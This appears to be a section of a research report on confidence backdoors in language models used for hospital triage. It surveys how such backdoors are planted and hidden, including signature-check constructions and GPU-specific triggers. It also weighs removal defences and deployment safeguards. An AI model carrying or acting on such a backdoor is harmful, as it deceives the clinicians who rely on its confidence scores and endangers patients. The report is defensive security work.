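The argument seems to cover the confidence backdoor of Zeng and colleagues, because the trigger affects training only by determining which questions get the flat target. The labelled examples are hard to obtain, however, because a correct answer with a low confidence score looks like a routine referral, whereas an ordinary backdoor may produce an obviously bad output that someone investigates.

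Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that an attacker with more control can hide a trigger much better. One of their constructions adds a digital signature check to any classifier. When the input contains a valid signature, the check overrides the classifier's output. Producing a valid signature requires the attacker's secret key. Without that key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography makes the same assumption.

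That guarantee applies to testers who can only query the model. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights, although even that person couldn't produce an input that activates it. In their stronger result, the backdoor is hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. That result covers only two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer and random features, and the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. It also assumes that certain problems about lattices, or about finding hidden structure in random data, are infeasible to solve.

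In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the stronger kind of guarantee to a large class of deep feed-forward networks. Even a defender with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably distinguish a backdoored model from an honest one. According to Khilar, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) covers pre-trained image models. Neither paper proves its result for the transformer language models that companies download and fine-tune. Kaneko cites a 2024 study in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic checks into a transformer's weights, but they claim only that a defender can't activate the backdoor, not that a defender can't see signs of it.

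Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a changed label, so their theorems don't formally cover confidence. But the signature check can set the output to anything, including the original answer with a different probability, so their argument about queries should also apply to confidence. In principle, a supplier who can edit a language model's weights directly could deliver a backdoored one that passes every calibration test an outsider can run through queries. The backdoor that Zeng and colleagues planted by fine-tuning has no such guarantee against detection.

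## Removing the backdoor or stripping the trigger from the input

A company that suspects a backdoor can try to remove it from the model's weights or filter the trigger out of each input. Zeng and colleagues tried both approaches on Mistral-7B with the text trigger. These appear to be the only published tests of defences against a confidence backdoor in a language model.

| Defence | Attack success rate (ASR) |
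|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Further training on 2,000 clean questions | 100% |
| ONION, a filter that deletes out-of-place words from the prompt | 98% |
| Pruning, which sets the 20% of weights nearest zero to zero | 76.8% |

### Why the three defences did so little

The further training was meant to return the model's probabilities to their original distribution. But a backdoored model already behaves almost normally on clean questions, so the training had little to correct. None of the training questions contained the trigger, so the loss did not penalise the flattened probabilities that the trigger produces.

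Ordinary backdoors also survive clean training. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, retrained all the weights of two Llama-2 chat models on 200 clean examples, and the average attack success rate (ASR) hardly changed. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, found that clean training with LoRA is also notably ineffective, partly because its updates are too weak.

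ONION uses a second language model, here Qwen2-1.5B, to measure a prompt's perplexity, which is high when the text contains words the model assigns low probability. It leaves out each word in turn and deletes it if perplexity drops enough without it. This works well when the trigger is a single nonsense word. In a fluent phrase, however, each word makes the next more predictable, so leaving one out can raise perplexity instead. When the trigger is a writing style, there is no single word to delete.

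An odd word is also harder to detect in a long prompt, because perplexity depends on the average log-probability of all the tokens. A token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 raises the perplexity of a 20-token sentence from 10 to about 16, but it raises the perplexity of a 200-token exam question from 10 to only 10.5.

Zeng and colleagues don't report how often ONION deleted the trigger. Deleting ordinary words by mistake can also make a model less certain, so an ASR of 98% doesn't prove that ONION left the trigger in the input.

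Pruning the smallest weights removes a backdoor only if the backdoor depends on them. LoRA training can change both large and small weights, so much of the backdoor may survive. An ASR of 76.8% again means that the trigger worked on about 54% of questions, after allowing for chance successes. Part of even this improvement may not be real, because pruning can also raise entropy on clean questions, which lowers ASR without weakening the backdoor.

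Zeng and colleagues don't report accuracy or calibration after any of the defences. Even a tiny rise in entropy counts as a successful attack, so the success rates don't show how large the remaining shift is. Further training could have done nothing or removed most of the harm, and the attack's success rate could still be 100%.

### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Newer methods try to weaken the mechanism a backdoor uses, so they don't need the trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) first measured how a trigger changes a model's activations, by subtracting the activations without the trigger from those with it. For backdoors with the same goal but different triggers, the changes often pointed in similar directions from the middle layers onward, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to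 0.8 for different types.

The repair takes advantage of this overlap in two steps:

1. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model on 200 examples that link a new, known trigger to the behaviour the attacker is thought to want.
2. The defender fine-tunes it again on 200 examples that pair the known trigger with correct behaviour.

If the two backdoors share a mechanism, the second step weakens both. Iwahana and colleagues tested this on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. ASR is the share of 99 such requests that the model didn't refuse when the unknown trigger was present. The table gives it before and after the repair, in per cent:

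| Model | Random string | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.8 → 1.0 | 92.9 → 7.1 | 77.8 → 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.8 → 1.0 | 87.9 → 3.0 | 74.7 → 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8 → 0.0 | 86.9 → 1.0 | 54.5 → 0.0 |

The dummy backdoor seems to matter. When the researchers simply trained Llama to refuse harmful requests, 24% to 88% of the attacks still worked. With pruning, 4-bit quantization (storing the weights less precisely) or CROW, at least 68% still worked. BEEAR cut the attack success rate for the random string to 8.1%, but the model's score for helpful answers fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. The dummy method kept that score roughly stable in Llama and Qwen. In Mistral the score fell by 10% to 13%, which seems to conflict with the paper's claim of no substantial degradation.

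The defender has to guess the attacker's goal correctly. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult users and the unknown one made it comply with harmful requests, the repair barely reduced the unknown backdoor's attack success rate. The tests measured only what the model wrote, not its confidence.

A version of this defense for confidence would teach the model to flatten its probabilities in response to a known trigger, then train it to give its normal probabilities with that trigger present. A second dummy backdoor would cover attacks that raise confidence. Guessing the attacker's goal should be easier here, since confidence can only go up or down. Nobody appears to have tried this defense, but *Backdoor Collapse* describes a similar two-stage method that reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41%.

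### Resetting the parts that different backdoors share

In November 2026, Antipov reported on three ways to disable backdoors before they activate, one of which came from a paper by Li and Kim. Li and Kim first located a backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They removed it by undoing the changes that the backdoor training had made to the MLP layers, which process each token separately, but undoing the changes to the attention layers didn't work. The backdoor also survived when they undid the changes in fewer than 12 consecutive MLP layers, so a repair has to change much of the network.

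Their repair makes six pairs of copies of the suspect model. One copy in each pair learns a new backdoor, with its own trigger and behaviour, and the other trains only on the same clean data. The difference between the two, $\Delta_i$, isolates the effect of learning a backdoor. Each channel $j$ in the MLP layers then gets a score:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert + \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<l}\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{l,j})\}$$

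Here $N$ is the number of pairs, and $\lambda$ is a weight of 0.01, unrelated to the constant in the attack's loss function. The first term is large when learning a backdoor changes the channel a lot, and the second when different backdoors change it in the same direction. Li and Kim reset the highest-scoring 3% of channels (8% in the larger model) to random values, then restored fluency with about 200 clean examples. These are average ASRs over five attacks, in per cent:

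| Model and behaviour | No defence | Clean training only | Reset and clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, changed sentiment | 28.2 | 30.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2-13B, changed sentiment | 52.4 | 52.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, needless refusal | 82.0 | 82.7 | 6.7 |
| Llama-2-13B, needless refusal | 87.7 | 87.8 | 26.5 |

(Li and Kim print 84.75 as the first figure in the last row, but their five results average 87.7.)

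The method works well except against attacks that make the larger model refuse needlessly, about a quarter of which still succeeded. The second term of the score did little to remove backdoors. In one test, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 10.3% without the term and to 10.7% with it, though accuracy was about half a point higher with it.

Li and Kim tested backdoors that alter sentiment, cause refusals or inject code, all of which change the text. They checked accuracy and dialogue quality afterwards, but not calibration. This is a serious gap for anyone who relies on the model's confidence. The entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied are also in the MLP layers, and resetting some of them could distort confidence on clean questions without changing accuracy.

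Another method in Antipov's report steers the malicious behaviour into one separate block during training, and the developer then switches that block off. In most tests on four families of models, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%. This could help a company that trains on data it doesn't trust, but not one that downloads a finished model.

### Removing a direction from an adapter

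The remaining method that Antipov describes edits a LoRA adapter without retraining it. An adapter adds the product of two small matrices, $BA$, to a weight matrix. The defender finds a direction $u$ along which the backdoor acts and removes it:

$$B' = (I - uu^{\top})B$$

Antipov reports that ASR fell from almost 100% to below 10%. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested several methods of this kind on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In one version, they compared the adapter's output with and without added words, then removed the direction that changed most in each part of the network. This took under five seconds and reduced ASR from 60.4% to zero on their standard benchmark. They didn't need to know the trigger, because polite phrases such as "thank you" revealed nearly the same direction.

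Their backdoors produced malicious text, such as harmful commands or links. But the method tests for a change in the adapter's output and doesn't require a changed answer, so it might also work on the adapters that Zeng and colleagues trained. This would be quick to test.

Fu and Gao then retrained the repaired adapters on five triggered examples. After one pass, adapters repaired with most of the existing methods they tested were back at an ASR of 92% to 100%. These methods included *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which realigns a suspect adapter with its trusted base model. A clean model was still at 0% after one pass, so the repairs had not fully removed the backdoor. A second pass brought the clean model to 100% too, so only the first pass distinguishes repaired models from a clean one. The result matters to a company that keeps fine-tuning a repaired model on data that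 may contain the trigger.

Fu and Gao's own repair removes six directions from both matrices and kept ASR at zero after the first pass. An extra step that restores directions from a harmless adapter lowered perplexity on clean text from 23.33 to 6.54. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical token probability, so that probability rose from about 0.04 to 0.15. ASR was zero with or without the extra step, which illustrates how little can be inferred about confidence from a low ASR.

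If the defender removes every direction, the adapter has no effect and the original model remains. This certainly removes a backdoor that is only in the adapter, but it also removes the useful fine-tuning.

### Partial repairs

A repair can stop a backdoor from producing malicious text without fully undoing it, but a partial repair isn't enough to restore the model's confidence. *Lethe* (2025), for example, weakens a backdoor by merging the suspect model with one trained on a small amount of clean data. If an ordinary backdoor turns A's lead of 3.81 logits over D into an equal lead for D, undoing just over half of that shift makes A the answer again, and greedy decoding shows no trace of the attack.

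Suppose a confidence backdoor cuts A's lead from 3.81 to 0.22. Undoing half the shift raises A's probability only from 0.20 to 0.60, so a gate with a threshold of 0.80 still refers the case. The repair has to undo about 77% of the shift before the gate accepts the answer. A repair's success rate on text backdoors therefore probably overstates how well it would restore a confidence score.

### Why recalibration can't repair triggered cases

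Temperature scaling seems like a natural remedy for a distorted score, but it applies one number to every question. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, with or without the trigger. It gives its top option 0.90 on clean questions and 0.25 on triggered ones, and splits the rest equally between five other options. The effect of different temperatures is:

| Temperature | Confidence, clean | Confidence, triggered | Actual accuracy |
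|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 0.134 | above 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The model is already calibrated on clean data, so the best temperature there is 1, which leaves confidence in the triggered answers at 0.25. A temperature of 0.134 would correct that confidence but make the model almost certain of every clean answer, including the 10% that are wrong. Adding a few triggered cases to the data doesn't help, because the best temperature would still be about 0.997 if they made up 1% of it.

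More flexible methods have the same problem if their only input is the confidence score, because they must treat a triggered answer scored at 0.25 the same as a genuinely doubtful answer with that score. A correction that also uses the question as input could separate them, but only if it detects the trigger.

Recalibration is still worthwhile after a repair because the repair may have changed the scores on clean questions. The company should refit the temperature and set the gate's threshold again on labelled cases it didn't use in the repair.

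### Checking a repair when the trigger is unknown

Without the trigger, nobody can measure the hidden backdoor's attack success rate. The best substitute is to rehearse the repair on a copy of the model. The tester plants a confidence backdoor with a known trigger in the copy, and a colleague who doesn't know the trigger carries out the repair. The tester then runs a paired test with the known trigger and records how far confidence still moves and how many answers cross the gate's threshold. The rehearsal should include backdoors that raise confidence and ones that lower it, with several kinds of trigger. Retraining the repaired copy on five triggered examples, as Fu and Gao did, would show whether the backdoor returns unusually fast.

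A successful rehearsal shows that the repair can remove backdoors like the planted one, but it doesn't prove that the original backdoor is gone. A dummy backdoor used in the repair can't serve as the test, because the repair trains directly against it.

The tester also needs to know what the repair does to a clean model. *Plato's Form* (2026) checks this for its own method, but compares only task performance. For a confidence gate, the comparison should include ECE, AUROC, the share of answers accepted and the error rate among them. It should also use the kind of answers the system gives in practice. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by steering, and found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage this does to written answers. Without the trigger, their steering worked no better than steering in random directions.

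To get evidence about the actual backdoor, the tester can run stored inputs from the working system through the model before and after the repair and compare the confidence scores, just as one would compare a fine-tuned model with its original. If the inputs whose confidence shifted have something in common, the tester can use labelled cases from that group to check whether the repaired model's confidence matches its accuracy. If no pattern appears, the repair may have failed, or the trigger may never have been in those inputs.

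A tester can sometimes activate a backdoor without guessing its exact trigger. Iwahana and colleagues trained a Llama model to react to one random string. Before any repair, it also complied with 33% of harmful requests containing a different made-up word, compared with 5% of those without one. A tester could therefore try many odd words on the suspect model and check whether any shift in confidence disappears after the repair. In Llama, however, backdoors with style and sentence-structure triggers barely reacted to the made-up word, so finding no shift would prove little.

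## Setting up a deployment that does not depend on one confidence score

No available test can show that a model is free of a confidence backdoor, so a deployer should make sure one false confidence score can't determine the outcome of a case by itself. Nobody has tested most of the ways to do this against a confidence backdoor. Some have worked against related attacks, and the rest are supported only by reasoning.

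### Which model to accept

The safest choice is usually for the deployer to download an open model from its original developer and do the fine-tuning itself. This stops an attacker like the one in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, who needed to control the loss function. It doesn't protect against a backdoor added by the original developer or whoever supplied the training data. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, shows only that the file is the one the developer published.

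A deployer that buys a fine-tuned model should ask for the adapter and the base model as separate files. It can then switch the adapter off and compare the two versions on its own cases. If a supplier delivers only merged weights and won't name the base model, the deployer can't make that comparison, which is a good reason to refuse the model.

The deployer should keep each outside data set in a separate batch and record which batches went into each version of the model. If a batch later looks suspicious, the deployer can retrain the model without it. The deployer should also write its own prompt, since a supplier could hide a trigger in a recommended one. These suggestions are based on reasoning, and nobody has measured how much risk they remove.

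Buying a suspect model and cleaning it is a poor alternative. Zeng and colleagues tried three repairs on a confidence backdoor in a language model, and all three left the backdoor working on most or all questions. No one has tested the other options in this section against such a backdoor.

### Testing on the machine that will run the model

A model can pass every test on an auditor's computer and behave differently on the deployer's. Computers round as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can slightly change the total. Different types of GPU can add in different orders, and so produce slightly different activations from the same model and input. *FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) used this difference as a backdoor trigger.

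The attack adds two LoRA adapters to a model. The first amplifies the rounding difference between types of machine until the model's activations clearly show which type it is running on. The second makes the model give the attacker's reply on the target type of machine and a normal reply elsewhere. The input needs no special phrase, but the attacker must know which model and type of machine the victim will use.

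In the main test, Qwen3-8B learned to write insecure code on Nvidia's A100 GPU but not on its H200. It gave insecure answers to 49.0% of the coding tasks on the A100 and 15.7% on the H200. With only the first adapter, the rate was 11.8%, because the tasks were hard enough to cause mistakes anyway. An auditor with an H200 could easily have missed the increase from 11.8% to 15.7%. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by less than two points.

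Loose and colleagues didn't try to change confidence this way. A version of their backdoor that did would affect every case on the target machine, so an ordinary calibration test on that machine should reveal it, even if the tester knew nothing about the trigger. A supplier could evade the test by making the backdoor depend on both the machine and a secret phrase.

In a smaller test of the attack, the model had to mark its replies with an invisible character that identified the GPU. Running the model at 32-bit precision cut the success rate from 100% to below 1%, and so did pruning a tenth of the weights (setting them to zero). Neither changed the benchmark scores by more than a point. However, 32-bit precision makes the model slower and uses more memory, and Loose and colleagues warn that an attacker who expected these defences might get around them. Pruning was also much less effective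 against Zeng and colleagues' backdoor.

The deployer should test on the same type of GPU as the live system, with the same software and numerical precision, and repeat the test after any change. Cloud services may move a model between types of GPU, so the contract should specify one type or list every type to test.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes tools for emergency triage. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their "use, outputs or ...". Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article lists backup systems as one way to achieve robustness.

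Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention calibration or confidence scores. It requires the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy, which a confidence backdoor leaves unchanged. Its wording on outputs and performance still seems broad enough to cover such a backdoor if an outsider plants it, but is harder to apply to an operator that tampers with its own model, like the lender in the Mirage attack, because the operator isn't an unauthorised third party. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions more generally.

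These duties don't yet apply in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Annex III includes emergency triage. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, expressly give a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department as an example, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* page.

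A triage tool may also fall under Annex I if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. For Annex I products, the Commission can limit some duties, including those in Article 15, where other EU law already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those limits. A hospital would be wise to plan for the earlier of the two dates.

If a supplier puts a model of triage tool on the market before the relevant date, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A hospital that buys a tool in 2027 therefore can't count on the Act to make the supplier guard against poisoning, and should put that duty in the contract.

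The hospital will also have its own duties, listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and inform the supplier and the authorities.

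### A second opinion from another source

A verifier is most useful against a backdoor that raises confidence. The deployer accepts an answer only if the model's confidence is above the threshold and the verifier also approves. The verifier should come from a different supplier and be built on a different base model.

The table uses the earlier example of a service with 10,000 cases, where an attacker raises confidence in a random 5%. We assume that the verifier rejects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, whatever their confidence score.

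| | Referred | Accepted | Errors accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no verifier | 2,000 | 8,000 | 240 | 3.0% |
| Confidence raised, no verifier | 1,900 | 8,100 | 278 | 3.4% |
| No attack, verifier | 2,920 | 7,080 | 96 | 1.4% |
| Confidence raised, verifier | 2,849 | 7,151 | 111 | 1.6% |

With a verifier, the service lets through fewer than half as many errors under attack as it does with no verifier and no attack. But the verifier adds 920 reviews when nobody is attacking. The assumed verifier is also better than most of those in the image study, and a weaker one would reject more right answers or miss more wrong ones.

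A verifier doesn't prevent the harm from lowered confidence, because the gate has already referred the case to a reviewer. Letting the verifier overrule a low score would save reviews, but anyone who could mislead the verifier could then get wrong answers accepted. It is safer to record the cases where confidence was low, the verifier approved and the reviewer upheld the answer. If many of them come from one source, something may be suppressing the model's confidence on inputs from that source.

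Attackers in the image study did the most damage when they had the verifier's scores or weights, so the deployer should hide the scores from users and limit how often someone can resubmit nearly the same case. A verifier whose weights aren't public should also help. These precautions are based on a related attack, and nobody has tried them against a planted backdoor.

A second check is more independent if it doesn't read free text. For example, a triage system could have a fixed rule that sends any patient with dangerous vital signs straight to a nurse. No phrase or writing style in a referral letter can affect this rule, but it catches only the dangers that show up in vital signs.

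### Guarantees against poisoned data

Some conformal methods come with a proof that a limited amount of poisoning can't change a prediction set, or can't reduce how often the sets contain the right answer. These methods could protect a deployer whose data comes partly from outsiders.

*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) describes a defence against poisoning of both the training data and the calibration cases, which are the labelled cases used to set the cutoff. Scholten and Günnemann divide the training data into separate parts, train one classifier on each, and score each option by the share of classifiers that choose it. Adding or removing one training example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

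The method also divides the calibration cases into parts and builds a prediction set from each. An option enters the final set only if it appears in enough of these sets. With ten sets and a target of 90%, the formula requires at least eight. If the right answer is in all ten, an attacker has to remove it from three, which means corrupting calibration cases in three different parts. The method calculates how much poisoning a given prediction set can withstand, which depends on how far each option's count is from the required number.

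Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, use one model and calculate how far an attacker could have moved the cutoff by altering at most $k$ calibration cases. They then use the most cautious cutoff in that range. In the worst case, each altered case moves the cutoff by one place in the sorted list. With 1,000 cases and a 90% target, allowing for 20 altered cases moves the cutoff from the 901st smallest value to the 921st, so the sets become about as large as ordinary sets with a 92% target.

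If the attacker could have altered 100 cases, the cutoff would have to be the 1,001st value, which does not exist, so every set would have to include every option. Between these extremes, a looser cutoff adds few options when the model is clearly more confident in one than in the others, and many when it is already unsure.

Scholten and Günnemann's method has different drawbacks. Each classifier learns from only a fraction of the data, which tends to make it less accurate, and the deployer has to run all of them on every case. They report that the prediction sets didn't grow too much on image tasks. For a language model, each classifier would probably be a separate fine-tuned adapter. If the adapters all started from the same backdoored base model, they could all inherit the backdoor, and the vote would then offer no protection.

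The proof for poisoned training data gives only limited protection when a live case contains a trigger. It compares what the system would return for the same input with clean and with poisoned data. It can cover an input that contains a trigger, but only if the number of poisoned examples stays within the limit and the attacker has changed nothing else. Even then, the set for that input may not contain the right answer, because the 90% coverage doesn't extend to triggered cases. The proof doesn't apply to the backdoor of Zeng and colleagues, because the attacker ran the whole training process and put the trigger in half the questions.

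Zargarbashi and colleagues also cover changed inputs by including every option whose score could reach the cutoff after any permitted change. The permitted changes are small, such as slight changes in pixel values or a limited number of flipped bits, and don't include rewriting a paragraph in another style.

A guarantee for a confidence gate has the same limitation, and is also easy to calculate wrongly. In Dong and Shinnou's method, the safety margin has to grow with the number of thresholds tested. If 10 of 500 accepted answers are wrong, testing 20 thresholds instead of one raises the exact upper bound on the error rate from about 3.4% to 4.5%. The paper's proof includes this correction, but its step-by-step algorithm leaves it out, so a deployer who copied the algorithm would get a weaker guarantee than the one proved.

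### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to cause mistakes. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) tested whether it also makes a model's confidence harder to manipulate. They took 23 image classifiers that others had trained this way and altered images to push entropy as high and as low as possible.

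On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the average gap between the highest and lowest entropy was 0.34 to 0.92, out of a possible 2.30. These figures exclude one model that Ledda and colleagues consider unreliable to measure. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the average gap was 1.35 to 2.27, out of a possible 6.91. None of the 23 models was ordinarily trained, so the comparison with undefended models relies on earlier work.

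The protection comes partly from making models underconfident. For two classes, Ledda and colleagues derive the confidence that adversarial training aims at:

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

Here $z$ is the true probability of the likelier class, and $\beta$ is how far the attacker can move the model's probability. If $z$ is 0.90 and $\beta$ is 0.20, the model reports 0.74. The effect can be larger in practice. One CIFAR-10 model was right on 92% of clean images, but its average confidence was about 32 points below that accuracy. A gate with a threshold of 0.80 would probably refer many of its correct answers even without an attack. Temperature scaling could raise the model's confidence, but would probably also let an attacker move it further.

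Some models remained vulnerable. In a test of telling familiar objects from unfamiliar ones, one model's AUROC fell from 0.840 to 0.348 under attack. Khanmohammadi and colleagues later tried to train probes in this way, but that also failed.

Adversarial training doesn't address a backdoor in a language model. The defender would need inputs that contain the trigger to train on, and a defender who had those could test and repair the model directly.

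### Watching referral rates

The deployer should track referrals separately for each source, such as a clinic, document type or language, and compare each with its own history. Suppose a clinic sends 200 cases a week and the gate normally refers 40 of them, or 20%. Chance alone often moves that count by about six.

If a trigger lowers confidence in 5% of the clinic's cases, referrals rise to 48 a week, which looks like an ordinary busy week. After ten weeks the total is 480 instead of 400, far more than chance would explain. If the trigger raises confidence instead, the ten-week total falls only to 380, which could easily be chance. Referral rates can therefore reveal lowered confidence, but they are a poor way to detect raised confidence unless the trigger is common. If every letter from the clinic contained the trigger, referrals would jump to 200 a week or drop to zero, which would be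 obvious within a week.

An alarm should trigger a paired test on cases from that source, because a change in the patients or the paperwork can also affect referrals. Nobody has tried this kind of monitoring on a confidence backdoor.

### Random checks

To find wrong answers that the gate accepts, someone has to review a random sample of cases whatever their score. If 0.1% of cases contain a trigger, the chance that $n$ random checks include at least one is

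$$1 - 0.999^n$$

This is 63% for 1,000 checks and 95% for 3,000. The gate already sends a fifth of cases to reviewers, so 1,000 checks require about 800 extra reviews, or 67 hours at five minutes each. For 3,000 checks, the extra reviews take 200 hours.

A reviewer can see a triggered case without recognising it. If the trigger lowers confidence, the reviewer sees a right answer with a low score, as already happens in 1,240 of the 2,000 referrals in the service with 10,000 cases. If the trigger raises confidence, only about one triggered case in ten has a wrong answer, so reviewers would need about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance of seeing even one such error. It would also appear among ordinary errors, since 3% of accepted answers are wrong without any attack.

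Random checks are therefore better used to find sources that need investigation. When a reviewer finds a confident error, the hospital can review other accepted cases from the same source. If six of 40 are wrong, when about one would be normal, the probability of doing at least that badly by chance is roughly 1 in 900. The hospital should then check new cases from that source, because a search through many sources will sometimes produce such a result by chance.

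Reviewers should give their own answer before they see the model's answer or score, so that neither influences them. They should also do this for referred cases, which adds little work because they review those anyway. The logs should include the full input, the score, the verifier's decision and the software version.

### A checklist for a hospital triage tool

The hours below are illustrations based on the examples above. They assume 10,000 cases, with a fifth of them referred for review and five minutes per review.

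| Step | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Get the base model from its developer and fine-tune it in-house | Reasoned only | Computing time and specialist staff |
| 2. Replace a suspect model instead of trying to clean it | Tested on a confidence backdoor: three repairs largely failed | A new model and a new round of testing |
| 3. Put protection against poisoning and notice of hardware changes in the contract | Reasoned only | Legal work, and possibly a higher price |
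| 4. Test calibration by source on the live type of machine | Tested on related attacks: tampered classifiers had large calibration errors, and *FloatDoor* showed that machines can differ | About 83 hours to label 1,000 cases, then machine time for each repeat |
| 5. Require approval from a verifier with a different origin | Tested on a related attack, with images | A second model and about 77 hours of extra reviews |
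| 6. Send patients with dangerous vital signs to a nurse whatever the score | Reasoned only | Some unnecessary referrals |
| 7. Track referral rates by source | Reasoned only | Some software, and regular staff time to read the results |
| 8. Check 1,000 random cases whatever their score | Reasoned only | About 67 hours of extra reviews |
| 9. Keep enough staff on call to triage without the tool | Reasoned only | Up to 667 extra hours if the tool is off for all 10,000 cases |
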